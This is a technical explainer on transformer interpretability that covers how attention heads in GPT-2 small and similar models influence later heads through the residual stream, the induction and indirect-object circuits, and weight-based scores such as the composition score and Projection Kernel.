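# How an Attention Head Influences Later Heads Through the Residual Stream

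## How attention heads pass information to later heads

A transformer is the type of neural network used in today's large language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at every position, computes a score called a logit for each possible next token. It does this with a stack of layers, each of which usually has two parts. Attention heads move information from one token position to another, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small block of artificial neurons, transforms the information at each position separately.

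Many of the things a transformer can do require an early attention head to prepare something that a head in a later layer uses. The early head can pass this information on only through the residual stream, a long vector carried at each token position. Every component adds its output to that vector, and every later component takes its input from it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) developed this fact into the framework that most later work on the subject uses. To trace the influence of one head (the source), a researcher has to work out what it adds to the stream (its write) and which later heads (the targets) respond to it.

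### The residual stream as a sum

Write $x_i^{\ell}$ for the stream at token position $i$ when layer $\ell$ receives it. Then, exactly,

$$x_i^{\ell} = e(t_i) + p(i) + \sum_{c\ \text{before}\ \ell} \Delta_c(i)$$

where $e(t_i)$ is the embedding (the vector that stands for token $t_i$), $p(i)$ is a vector for the position, and $\Delta_c(i)$ is the write of component $c$, a head or an MLP, at that position. Some newer designs bring position in elsewhere and have no $p(i)$. The rest of the equation stands.

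The stream is a sum, so layers add to it without overwriting what is already there. When layer 10 reads the stream, the output of a layer-4 head is still in it as one term. A later component can remove that term only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this. The first step of reading is also linear. A head multiplies the stream by a matrix $M$, and $M$ times a sum is the sum of $M$ times each term, so a target's input splits into one piece per earlier component. Multiplying a source's output weights by a target's input weights therefore gives a single matrix that connects the two directly. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. Each such direct connection is one hop, however many layers it skips.

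The residual stream of GPT-2 small, the smallest of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 language models and the usual test model in this field, has 768 dimensions. Each head writes to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions, so two heads could in principle use separate subspaces and never interact. But the model has 144 heads (12 in each of 12 layers), and their outputs total 9,216 dimensions, twelve times what the stream can hold separately. The MLPs add 36,864 neurons that write to the same stream. We should therefore expect some overlap between a given source and target by chance, and a measurement of overlap means little without a baseline.

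### What one head computes

Let every stream vector be a column of 768 numbers. A head has four weight matrices. The query, key and value matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ have shape 64 × 768 and project stream vectors down to 64 dimensions. The output matrix $W_O$ has shape 768 × 64 and projects the result back to 768. If we ignore bias terms and normalization, the head works in three steps.

1. At each position it computes a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$.
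2. For each position $i$ and each position $j$ at or before it, it computes an attention score $s_{ij} = q_i^{\top} k_j / \sqrt{64}$. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their total, turns them into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one over $j$.
3. It averages the values with those weights and writes $\Delta(i) = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$ into the stream at position $i$.

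Queries, keys and values are internal bookkeeping. If one rotates the queries and the keys by the same rotation of the 64-dimensional head space, every score stays the same. What matters to the rest of the model is a pair of products, the QK matrix $W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$ and the OV matrix $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$. With them the head reduces to two lines:

$$s_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{8}\, x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad \Delta(i) = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

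The QK matrix determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix determines what it moves from there. Both matrices are 768 × 768 but have rank at most 64, because the head has only 64 dimensions.

Papers write the same operations in different notation. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses row vectors, so its OV matrix is $W_V W_O$. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) uses column vectors but stores all four weight matrices as 768 × 64, which changes where the transposes appear in its formulas. Applying one paper's formula to weights in another paper's layout can leave a matrix transposed and give plausible but wrong numbers. Wang's code checks for this mistake when it loads a model.

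### Three channels into a target head

A source's write can enter a target through the query, the key or the value.

In the query channel, the source writes at the position the target attends *from*, which changes the query and therefore which earlier positions match it. In the key channel, the source writes at a position the target might attend *to*, which makes that position a better or worse match. Both channels change the target's attention pattern. In the value channel, the pattern stays the same, but the source writes at a position the target already attends to, and the target moves part of that write to its own position. Elhage and colleagues named these three effects Q-, K- and V-composition.

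A short calculation separates the two attention channels. Let $w_i$ be the source's write at position $i$ and $r_i$ everything else in the stream there, so that $x_i = r_i + w_i$. Putting this into the target's attention score gives, as Wang shows,

$$8\, s_{ij} = r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j + \underbrace{r_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, w_j}_{\text{key channel}} + \underbrace{w_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, r_j}_{\text{query channel}} + \underbrace{w_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, w_j}_{\text{both at once}}$$

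The split is exact, and the same source can enter a target through several channels on the same prompt. Wang also proves that the "both at once" term, when its strength is computed from the weights and suitably normalized, is never stronger than the key or the query channel alone. Wang therefore does not count it as a channel. The term can still be sizeable on a particular prompt, so anyone who measures activations has to decide how to account for it.

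For the value channel, the source contributes $\sum_j A_{ij} W_{OV} w_j$ to the target's output. With the attention patterns fixed, the whole path is linear, and the source and target together act like one head whose OV matrix is the product of theirs. Elhage and colleagues call this combination a virtual attention head. They found that virtual heads did little in the small two-layer model they analyzed, and guessed that larger models would use them more.

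Heads in the same layer all read the same input, so a source head can only feed target heads in later layers. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of an earlier and a later layer, each with 144 pairs of heads, which makes 9,504 source–target pairs. Each pair has three channels, so there are 28,512 combinations to consider, not counting the choice of prompt or token position.

### What "influence" can mean

The claim that one head influences another can mean three things, none of which guarantees the next: the weights allow the connection, the source head contributed a certain amount to the target head's input on a certain prompt, or the target head behaves differently when the source head changes.

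The weights of two heads show whether the directions the source writes along match the directions the target reads. If they match, the source can pass information to the target, but it may seldom write along those directions on ordinary text, or the target may seldom attend to the positions where it does. Wang says his own weight-based map charts "potential connectivity, not traffic".

On an actual prompt, a source head can contribute a lot to a target head's attention scores with little or no effect on the target's attention pattern. If the source adds 5 to the target's score for every earlier position, the softmax cancels the contribution completely, since only differences between scores affect the pattern. The pattern also hardly changes when the target is saturated, for example when it already places 99% of its attention on one token and that token's score rises further. Elhage and colleagues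 warn that gradients, which measure the response to tiny changes, can be small under saturation, making a source the target wholly depends on look unimportant.

The remaining option is to change the source head's output and measure how the target changes. The result depends on what replaces the output (zero, an average, or its value on another prompt) and on whether the rest of the model can respond. The change in the target is the source's direct effect if every component between them is held at its original output, and its total effect if those components can all respond. A source can have a large total effect but no direct effect when other heads relay its influence. It can also have a large direct effect but no total effect when other heads compensate for the loss of its output.

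The standard technique for isolating a direct effect is path patching, which replaces a source's output only along a chosen route. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the technique under that name. Its version freezes the other heads but recomputes the MLPs, so the "direct" effects it measures include those that travel from source to target through an MLP.

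### The induction circuit

Researchers test almost every method of mapping heads on two circuits in GPT-2 small, because they already have a fair idea of which heads in those circuits pass information to which others.

Induction is the simpler. Suppose a text contains "copper kettle" and, much later, "copper" again. A model that has picked up the pair from the text should now predict "kettle". In the usual account, which Li, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, set out step by step, two heads share the work:

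1. At the first "kettle", a previous-token head attends one position back and writes information about "copper" into the stream at "kettle".
2. At the second "copper", an induction head forms a query from the current token. The key at "kettle" now contains "copper", thanks to the earlier write, so the two match and the induction head attends to "kettle".
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies "kettle" to the current position, which raises its logit.

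The previous-token head connects to the induction head through the key channel. In GPT-2 small, the main previous-token head is L4H11 (layer 4, head 11, counting both from zero), and L2H2 is a second. The induction heads include L5H1, L5H5 and L6H9. Wang and colleagues found that L4H11 and L2H2 attend to the previous token more strongly than any other head on random text, and that corrupting the route from these two heads into the induction heads' keys hurts the model's performance. Using only the weights, Wang ranks L4H11 as the strongest key-channel source for each of the model's five main induction heads. Few head-to-head connections have all three kinds of evidence, so it is reasonable to expect a new method to recover at least this one.

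The same behaviour could also arise through the induction head's *query*. A duplicate-token head at the second "copper" could write the position of the previous "copper" into the stream, and the induction head could use it to find the next position. Small models can learn either version. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that affect the induction heads' queries and found no significant effect.

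An attention pattern alone does not show which earlier heads a head depends on. The induction head's pattern shows that it attends to "kettle", but not that it needs L4H11's output to locate that token. An induction head can also depend on more than one earlier head. Elhage and colleagues first published a diagram in which a single first-layer head fed the induction heads of their two-layer model. They later found that a bug in their software had made the diagram wrong. The corrected version shows that two of the induction heads also use the output of a head that attends to the last several tokens.

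### The indirect-object circuit

The other, larger test case is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name in 99.3% of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output and identified 26 heads in seven classes.

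| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends mainly to | Effect of the write |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | L0H1, L3H0; less clearly L0H10 | second "John" | first "John" | passes on where "John" stood before |
| Previous-token | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | first "John" | puts "John" into the key at "went" |
| Induction | L5H5, L6H9; less clearly L5H8, L5H9 | second "John" | "went" | passes on where "John" stood before |
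| S-inhibition | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | final "to" | second "John" | steers the name movers' queries away from "John" |
| Name-mover | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | L10H7, L11H10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | L9H0, L9H7, L10H1, L10H2, L10H6, L10H10, L11H2, L11H9 | final "to" | varies | small until the name movers fail |

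The "S" in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. Without the S-inhibition heads, which stop the name movers from copying the repeated name, the name movers would copy either name.

A single chain through this circuit uses all three channels. L4H11 feeds the induction heads through their keys. The induction heads feed the S-inhibition heads through their values, and the S-inhibition heads feed the name movers through their queries. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) uses L3H0 to L7H9 as its standard example of the value channel and L7H9 to L9H9 as its example of the query channel. Both connections skip at least one layer.

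The heads in this chain mostly pass on a token's position. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences, which carried a false position for "John", a false name, or both. The logit difference was approximately $2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$, where $P$ is 1 for the true position and −1 for the inverted one, and $T$ is 1 for the true name, 0 for a random name and −1 for the swapped one. Position therefore had more than twice as much effect as the name. The induction heads, which copy a token to the output in other settings, supply a location here, so a head's label from one task is a poor guide to where its output is used in another.

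A head's direct and total effects can differ, both early and late in the circuit. L4H11 is not among the heads with a notable direct effect on the S-inhibition heads' values, but it affects them through the induction heads. The name movers have the largest positive direct effects on the output, yet when Wang and colleagues disabled all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup name movers took over. A method that scored heads by total effect alone could therefore rank the name movers as nearly useless.

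The circuit is an imperfect standard for checking new maps of the connections between heads. Although it keeps 87% of the full model's logit difference when every other head is replaced by its average output, the 26 heads are not the whole mechanism. A search for damaging combinations found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by up to 3.09 in logit difference. The prompts also came from only 15 sentence templates and variants that swap the order of the names. If a new map shows a strong connection that the circuit lacks, the map may well be right.

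### What normalization and MLPs do to the picture

GPT-2 normalizes the residual stream before passing it to the attention heads. The normalization layer (LayerNorm) subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division can be folded into the weights in advance. The division depends on everything in the stream at that position, so changing one source slightly rescales what the target receives from all the others. For a fixed target position, the factor is the same for every source, so it does not change their ranking, but comparisons between different targets or prompts are less reliable. Many newer models, including Llama 2, use a variant called RMSNorm, which omits the mean subtraction and keeps a similar division.

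MLPs are a more serious complication. Elhage and colleagues developed their framework on models without MLPs, which hold about two thirds of the parameters in a standard transformer. The residual stream is still an exact sum, with each MLP's output as one more term. But an MLP's neurons apply a nonlinear function to their input, so no product of weight matrices describes how the MLP transforms a head's output, and no exact rule divides the MLP's output among the heads that contributed to its input.

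How much the MLPs matter depends on the task, and even for IOI the evidence is mixed. Wang and colleagues left MLPs out of their circuit. When they disabled the model's MLPs one at a time, only the first made much difference, reversing the sign of the logit difference. But when they disabled all the later MLPs together, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, and the model preferred the wrong name, "John".

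## Scoring a pair of heads from their weights

Comparing weights takes the least compute of any way to look for connections between heads, since it needs no prompt or forward pass. One multiplies the matrix through which the source head writes by the matrix through which the target head reads, and checks how large the product is. Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard measure, the composition score, and much of the later work on weights has been an attempt to fix it.

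### The composition score

Let $W$ be the source's write matrix, which is its OV matrix, and $R$ the target's read matrix. The score is

$$\mathrm{CS}(R, W) = \frac{\lVert R\,W \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F\,\lVert W \rVert_F}$$

where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Multiplying either matrix by a constant changes the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the overall size of the weights drops out. The score is 0 if the target reads none of the directions the source writes along, and it cannot exceed 1. The source's matrix is the same in every channel, but the target's is not:

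| Channel | Target's read matrix $R$ | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Query | $W_{QK}^{\top}$ | $W_{QK}^{\top}\, W_{OV}$ |
| Key | $W_{QK}$ | $W_{QK}\, W_{OV}$ |
| Value | the target's own $W_{OV}$ | $W_{OV}^{\text{target}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{source}}$ |

The query row has a transpose because a write in the query channel enters the attention score $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$ from the left. Without the transpose, the formula gives the key score instead.

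The Frobenius norm of a matrix is also the typical (root-mean-square) length of its output when its inputs are random vectors that favour no direction. The numerator therefore measures how strongly random input to the source would register in the target. But as Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) point out in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, the vectors in a real residual stream favour some directions. Two heads can therefore score high because of directions that ordinary text hardly uses.

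### Gains, angles and chance

The singular value decomposition (SVD) shows what the score depends on by splitting a matrix into a sum of rank-one parts. Each part takes the input's component along one direction, multiplies it by a gain (the singular value), and outputs the result along another direction. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such parts.

Let the source's parts have write directions $u_j$ and gains $\sigma_j$, and let the target's read matrix have read directions $b_i$ and gains $\tau_i$. The directions are unit vectors, and those within one head are perpendicular to each other. This makes all the cross terms in the norm of the product vanish, and what remains is

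$$\mathrm{CS}^2 = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} p_i\, q_j \cos^2\!\angle(b_i, u_j), \qquad p_i = \frac{\tau_i^2}{\sum_k \tau_k^2}, \quad q_j = \frac{\sigma_j^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}.$$

The $p_i$ add up to one, as do the $q_j$, so the squared score is a weighted average of 4,096 squared cosines, one for each pairing of a read direction with a write direction. The directions with the highest gains get the most weight.

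The same formula gives the chance level. In a stream of $d$ dimensions, the squared cosines between one direction and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so a randomly oriented direction has an average squared cosine of $1/d$ with any of them. A weighted average of these terms also averages $1/d$, whatever the gains are. For GPT-2 small, where $d = 768$, this corresponds to a score of about $\sqrt{1/768} \approx 0.036$.

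If two heads have rank one, the source writes along a single direction and the target reads a single direction. When the angle between these directions is 60 degrees, the composition score is the cosine of that angle, 0.5. In a toy model with a 4-dimensional stream, this is exactly the chance level, $1/\sqrt{4} = 0.5$. In a 768-dimensional stream, it is nearly fourteen times the chance level. Composition scores from models of different widths are therefore comparable only after dividing each score by the chance level for its model.

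A second example shows how the gains affect the score when two heads have exactly one dimension in common. Both heads have rank two, and each carries 90% of its squared gain on one direction and 10% on the other. If the source's strong write direction coincides with the target's strong read direction, and the remaining two directions are perpendicular to everything else, then $\mathrm{CS}^2 = 0.9 \times 0.9$ and the score is 0.9. If the heads share only their weak directions, $\mathrm{CS}^2 = 0.1 \times 0.1$ and the score is 0.1. A strong direction matched with a weak one gives 0.3.

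A pair of heads can also match well and still score low. Suppose the source writes to exactly the 64-dimensional subspace that the target reads, with equal gain everywhere. Only 64 of the 4,096 pairings have a cosine of 1 and the rest have 0, so the score is $\sqrt{64/4096} = 0.125$. To reach 1, both heads would need to put all their gain on one direction. Trained heads lie in between. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that, for most of the top-scoring pairs in GPT-2 small, between ten and a hundred of the 4,096 terms make up nearly the whole squared score.

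### Splitting a head into rank-one parts

The composition score worked reasonably well on small models. Elhage and colleagues used it to find the link from previous-token heads to induction heads in their two-layer model. Merullo and colleagues later tried it on GPT-2 small, where they already knew which heads in the IOI circuit fed which others. The known pairs did not reliably score higher than pairs with a random head.

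They then used the SVD to split the source head into 64 rank-one parts and scored each one against the target separately. Besides giving finer resolution, this counts a direction that the source writes along only weakly as much as its strongest one, because a rank-one part has a single gain, which appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the score and cancels.

The known connections then stood out. Component 2 of L8H6 (counting from zero, in order of gain) scored five standard deviations above the average of that head's components when paired with the query channel of the name mover L9H9. For comparison, the largest of 64 draws from a normal distribution is typically a little over two standard deviations above the mean. The other S-inhibition heads also had one dominant component each. L3H0, a duplicate-token head, had two, through which it influences the S-inhibition heads' values.

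A high score describes only geometry, so Merullo and colleagues edited the weights to test whether the parts mattered. They set one gain of a head's OV matrix to zero, left the other 63 unchanged and ran the model on IOI sentences. They measured the effect with the inhibition score, which is L9H9's attention to "Mary" minus its attention to the first "John". Deleting the top-scoring part of a single S-inhibition head generally lowered the inhibition score by 7–14%, but doing so in L7H3 had little effect.

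Those are modest drops, but each comes from removing one of 64 directions in one of four heads that do similar work. A companion experiment kept only one part per S-inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3 when the composition score was used to choose the parts, and to 0.04 when each head kept its highest-gain part. The heads pass on this signal along directions that are not their strongest, which helps explain why the undecomposed score did not detect it.

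The components also had interpretable functions. Merullo and colleagues replaced the whole output of L8H10 with a vector along the write direction of its component 1, scaled up or down. Scaling it one way made L9H9 attend less to the first name in the sentence, and scaling it the other way made L9H9 attend less to the second. The effect did not depend on which names were used, which is consistent with the earlier finding that S-inhibition heads mostly pass on position information.

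They then swapped the contents of these subspaces between matched sentences. The swap removed 97.5% of the logit difference on average and changed the model's answer in 35% of cases. The subspaces, found from the weights alone, were nearly as good a target for intervention as a direction that other researchers had optimized directly for this effect. That direction removed 111.5% of the logit difference and changed the answer in 45.1% of cases.

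The same directions matter outside IOI. Merullo and colleagues tested a task in which one sentence lists several objects, a second repeats all but one, and the model must supply the missing object. Steering three of these components according to the position of the right answer raised accuracy with three objects from 64% to 86%. They also found a head in another small model, Pythia-160m, that inhibits a name mover mainly through one component.

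The decomposition did not simplify the key channel between the previous-token head L4H11 and the induction head L5H5, where no part stood out. This is probably because the channel has to carry more information. An S-inhibition head has to indicate which of two names to avoid, and one dimension is enough for that. But a previous-token head has to pass on which token came before, out of a vocabulary of about 50,000, and the induction head has to match it.

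The method also worked best with a known starting point. Merullo and colleagues started from component 6 of L7H9, which they chose because they already knew the IOI circuit, and recovered most of that circuit from weights. However, they judged by eye which heads stood out.

The search for new connections gave a less clear result. Component 0 of L8H3 had a very high score with L9H9's query channel, a connection no one had described before. The head does not copy tokens, and deleting the component changed the inhibition score on IOI by less than 0.01. On ordinary text, L8H3 tends to attend to words that could plausibly come next, such as "pork" after "eating". Adding the component's write direction to the stream made L9H9 attend to the same words slightly more on average, but inconsistently across examples. The score therefore identified a connection, but its purpose remained unknown, as did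 whether it had much effect.

### The Projection Kernel

Yamagiwa and colleagues deal with the gains by discarding them on both sides. They compare the 64-dimensional subspace to which the source can write with the 64-dimensional subspace that the target reads, and they measure the overlap by principal angles. To find the first principal angle, choose one unit vector from each subspace so that the angle between the two is as small as possible. For the second, do the same among vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and continue until there are 64 angles. The Projection Kernel is

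$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \cos^2\theta_i = \lVert U^{\top} U' \rVert_F^2$$

where the columns of $U$ and $U'$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. In practice nobody needs to search for the angles. One takes $W_O$ from the source and the transpose of $W_Q$, $W_K$ or $W_V$ from the target, makes the columns of each perpendicular and of unit length, multiplies, and adds up the squared entries.

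The result runs from 0 to 64 and behaves like a count of shared dimensions. In the rank-two example above, it is 1 in every case. It is also closely related to the composition score. When all 64 gains in both heads are equal, $\mathrm{PK} = (64 \cdot \mathrm{CS})^2$.

The chance level is $64^2/768 \approx 5.33$. Yamagiwa and colleagues compare this to placing red balls in 64 of 768 boxes at random, then blue balls in 64 boxes at random, after which 5.33 boxes hold both colours on average. By the formula they derive, the standard deviation for random subspaces of this size is only about 0.11.

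When Yamagiwa and colleagues compared weights of the same type across all pairs of heads in a trained model (queries with queries, keys with keys and so on), the average score was 7.65, well above the random baseline of 5.33. Almost any two trained heads have more in common than random matrices do, so a score above 5.33 is weak evidence that a particular pair is special.

The two measures mostly agree over all 9,504 source–target pairs in GPT-2 small, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89 depending on the channel. Among pairs in the top 3% by either measure, the correlation falls to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of that fall is an artefact, because selecting pairs that are high on at least one measure lowers the correlation. The choice of measure still matters for the top-ranked pairs, which are the ones researchers look at.

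For example, the S-inhibition head L8H10 has some of the highest query-channel kernels in the model with the name mover L9H6 and the backup name movers L10H1 and L10H6. None of these connections ranks in the top 30 for that channel by composition score. In a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, the kernel was large for the links from both main previous-token heads to the main induction head, but the composition score was large for only one of those links.

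### How well the scores recover the IOI heads

To compare the measures more systematically, Yamagiwa and colleagues tested how well each one picks out heads with known roles. They labelled 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, ranked all source–target pairs by score, and went down the list. At each point they calculated precision (the share of heads so far that have a label) and recall (the share of labelled heads found so far). The area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC) summarizes the ranking in one number. A random ranking would score about 0.25, the share of heads that have labels.

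They repeated the test on two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, with 44 of 384 and 41 of 336 heads labelled.

| Model | Measure | Query | Key | Value | Average | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Projection Kernel | 0.446 | 0.451 | 0.289 | 0.395 | 0.25 |
| | Composition score | 0.227 | 0.352 | 0.215 | 0.265 | 0.25 |
| BLOOM-560M | Projection Kernel | 0.358 | 0.283 | 0.164 | 0.268 | 0.11 |
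| | Composition score | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.141 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | Projection Kernel | 0.247 | 0.369 | 0.137 | 0.251 | 0.12 |
| | Composition score | 0.140 | 0.275 | 0.156 | 0.190 | 0.12 |

In GPT-2 small, the composition score is barely better than a random ranking on average, and slightly worse in the query and value channels. This agrees with what Merullo and colleagues found. The kernel's average is about 1.6 times the random level in GPT-2 small and more than twice that level in the other two models, even though the raw numbers are lower there.

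The value channel is the exception. There, the kernel scores 0.289 in GPT-2 small, which is close to random, and the composition score does slightly better than the kernel in Qwen2. Of the 20 head pairs with the highest value-channel kernels in GPT-2 small, only one consists of two labelled heads, L10H0 and L11H3.

Part of the explanation may be that value connections can be very narrow. If L3H0 reaches L7H9 through two of its 64 directions, those two can add at most 2 to a sum that starts from a baseline of over 5. Narrowness cannot be the full explanation, because the S-inhibition heads' query connections are just as narrow and the kernel ranks some of them near the top.

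The test is also indirect, because a ranking scores well if it places labelled *heads* near the top, whether or not the pairs are known connections. A measure can therefore do well by favouring the right part of the model. Linear CKA and Procrustes similarity, two general-purpose measures of matrix similarity, scored 0.409 and 0.428 on the value channel in GPT-2 small, well above the kernel. Among the top 60 connections (20 per channel), linear CKA also had 22 with a label at both ends, compared with 18 for the kernel. But nearly all the connections the two measures ranked highly are in the late layers, where many of the labelled heads are, and they missed the early heads altogether.

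The labels also limit this test. Yamagiwa and colleagues added twelve of the 36, mostly for heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated sequences of random tokens. A connection to an unlabeled head would count as a mistake, even though that head may be important in a task no one has studied. Some connections that the IOI work established, including those from duplicate-token and induction heads to the S-inhibition heads, are missing even from the 30 highest kernels per channel. Agreement with the labels is good evidence that a measure detects something real, but a small difference between two measures on this test is weak evidence that one is better.

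### Matching subspaces in the induction circuit

Induction allows a sharper test, because theory predicts what the product of the two heads' matrices should look like. The induction head compares the current token with a token that the previous-token head has copied, so the combined matrix $W_{QK} W_{OV}$ should give a high value when the two tokens are the same. It does this if it resembles a multiple of the identity matrix plus noise. The composition score doesn't test for this because it depends only on how much of the source's output the target reads. It would be just as high if the combined matrix matched each token with the wrong one.

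*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) defines two scores for a pair of heads. The diagonal score subtracts the average of all entries of $W_{QK} W_{OV}$ from the average diagonal entry, then divides by the standard deviation of all entries. The subspace-matching score is the highest cosine between any vector in the span of the source head's ten strongest write directions and any vector in the span of the target head's ten strongest read directions.

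Taking a maximum raises the chance level considerably. For two random 10-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream, the chance level is about 0.2, compared with 0.036 for the composition score.

They tracked both scores while training a two-layer model, with one attention head per layer, to continue repeated segments in random sequences. For roughly the first 2,000 steps, the model learned only which tokens were common. Then both scores jumped as the heads came to match. At the same time, the error fell on test sequences with longer segments and a different mix of tokens, which showed that the model had learned to copy in general.

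In pretrained models, including GPT-2, pairs of leading previous-token and induction heads also scored higher than random pairs. Song and colleagues then tested whether the matches were specific to each pair or whether many heads shared one subspace. Shuffling the QK matrices among the induction heads changed the probability of the correct token only mildly, but replacing them with QK matrices from random other heads reduced it sharply.

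In a second experiment, they combined the induction heads' QK matrices and extracted the main read directions (50 for GPT-2). They edited a quarter of all heads so that their attention scores could use only the subspace spanned by these directions, and the model still copied well. When they instead blocked only this subspace, accuracy collapsed.

Their result is consistent with Merullo and colleagues' failure to simplify the key channel. Fifty dimensions are a small fraction of the 768 in the stream but most of the 64 in a head, so no single part of one head should stand out. The shared subspace also makes it harder to find the later head that a source head influences most. If the induction heads can exchange QK matrices with little harm, a previous-token head will match several of them about equally well, and small differences in score will not show which one depends on it most. However,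 Song and colleagues selected the heads for these interventions by their diagonal scores, so the result describes heads whose weights were already known to match.

### What the weights leave out

Some of the gaps come from normalization. The target's raw weights do not include LayerNorm's learned scale. Folding the scale and the subtraction of the mean into the weights leaves the model's output unchanged but can change the scores.

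Yamagiwa and colleagues counted how many of the top 60 connections in GPT-2 small had a label at both ends, before and after such preprocessing. The count fell from 18 to 17 for the kernel and from 3 to 0 for the composition score. The folded weights are arguably better to use, since they include the scaling that the target's input goes through.

The same script can give different composition scores under different versions of TransformerLens, a widely used software library for this kind of research. The library long folded the weights by default when loading a model, but the loader introduced with version 3.0.0 in April 2026 keeps the original weights unless the user asks otherwise. Version 4.0.0 removed the old loader in September.

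The weights also don't show where in a text a source head writes, since a pair of heads has the same score per channel at every position in every text. The scores cover only the direct path from one head to the other, so they miss any influence that passes through an MLP.

Many current models use rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. The effective QK matrix is then different for every distance between two tokens, so Merullo and colleagues could not calculate query and key scores for these models. The Projection Kernel partly avoids this problem because the rotation happens inside the 64-dimensional head space and doesn't change the subspace that the head reads. However, whether a match leads to attention still depends on the distance.

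A harder problem is that some models share weights between heads. In GPT-2 small, every head has its own key and value weights, but in Qwen2-0.5B, each layer has 14 heads with separate query weights and only two sets of key and value weights, so seven heads share each set. The kernel for the key or value channel uses only these shared weights from the target head, so all seven heads get the same score. This score can show that a source head's write matches what the group reads, but not which of the seven heads responds to it.

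## Mapping every pair of heads from the weights

Scoring known pairs shows whether a measure works, but finding unknown connections requires scoring every pair and deciding which scores are high enough to matter. Wang did this with the composition score for seven models: GPT-2 small, medium and large, GPT-Neo-125M, and the Pythia models with 160 million, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. A neuron also reads along one direction and writes along another, so his communication map includes MLP neurons as well as heads, along with the embedding and unembedding matrices. The map has over 130 billion candidate connections in the largest Pythia model and about 630 million in GPT-2 small, where only 28,512 are between heads.

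The computation is cheap because it never has to build the 768 × 768 products. In the key channel, for example,

$$\lVert W_{QK} W_{OV} \rVert_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\!\left(X^{\top} g_Q\, X\, g_V\right), \qquad X = W_K W_O, \quad g_Q = W_Q W_Q^{\top}, \quad g_V = W_V W_V^{\top}$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the target, $W_V$ and $W_O$ belong to the source, and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Every matrix on the right is 64 × 64. The result is exact, and each pair takes 144 times less arithmetic. On one consumer graphics card, the full map takes 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B.

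### Comparing each pair with chance

Wang's first baseline keeps both heads' gains and rotates one head's directions at random. The squared score then averages $1/d$, as before. To tell how unusual a trained pair is, one also needs the spread around that average, for which Wang gives an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{CS}^2) = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)} \left(\sum_i p_i^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right)\left(\sum_j q_j^2 - \frac{1}{d}\right), \qquad z = \frac{\mathrm{CS}^2 - 1/d}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{CS}^2)}}$$

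As before, $p_i$ and $q_j$ are the target's and the source's shares of squared gain. If a head spreads its gain over many directions, accidental overlaps average out and the standard deviation is small. The z-score is the number of standard deviations a pair is from chance.

Wang checked the formula on the pair L4H7 to L8H10 with 4,000 random rotations. The rotated scores followed a nearly normal distribution, and the trained pair had a z-score of 15.7.

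A z-score measures how surprising an overlap is, not how large it is. For this pair, a composition score of 0 would have a z-score of −36, so one standard deviation is 1/36 of the chance level. The trained pair's squared score is therefore about 44% above chance, which makes its composition score roughly 0.043 instead of 0.036. If all gains were equal, a z-score of 16 would mean fewer than two shared dimensions beyond the 5.33 expected by chance.

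Wang calls a pair super-coupled if its z-score is at least 2 and avoidant if the score is at most −2. The table gives the percentage of head pairs above and below chance by this standard.

| Model | Key: above / below | Query: above / below | Value: above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
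| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160m | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
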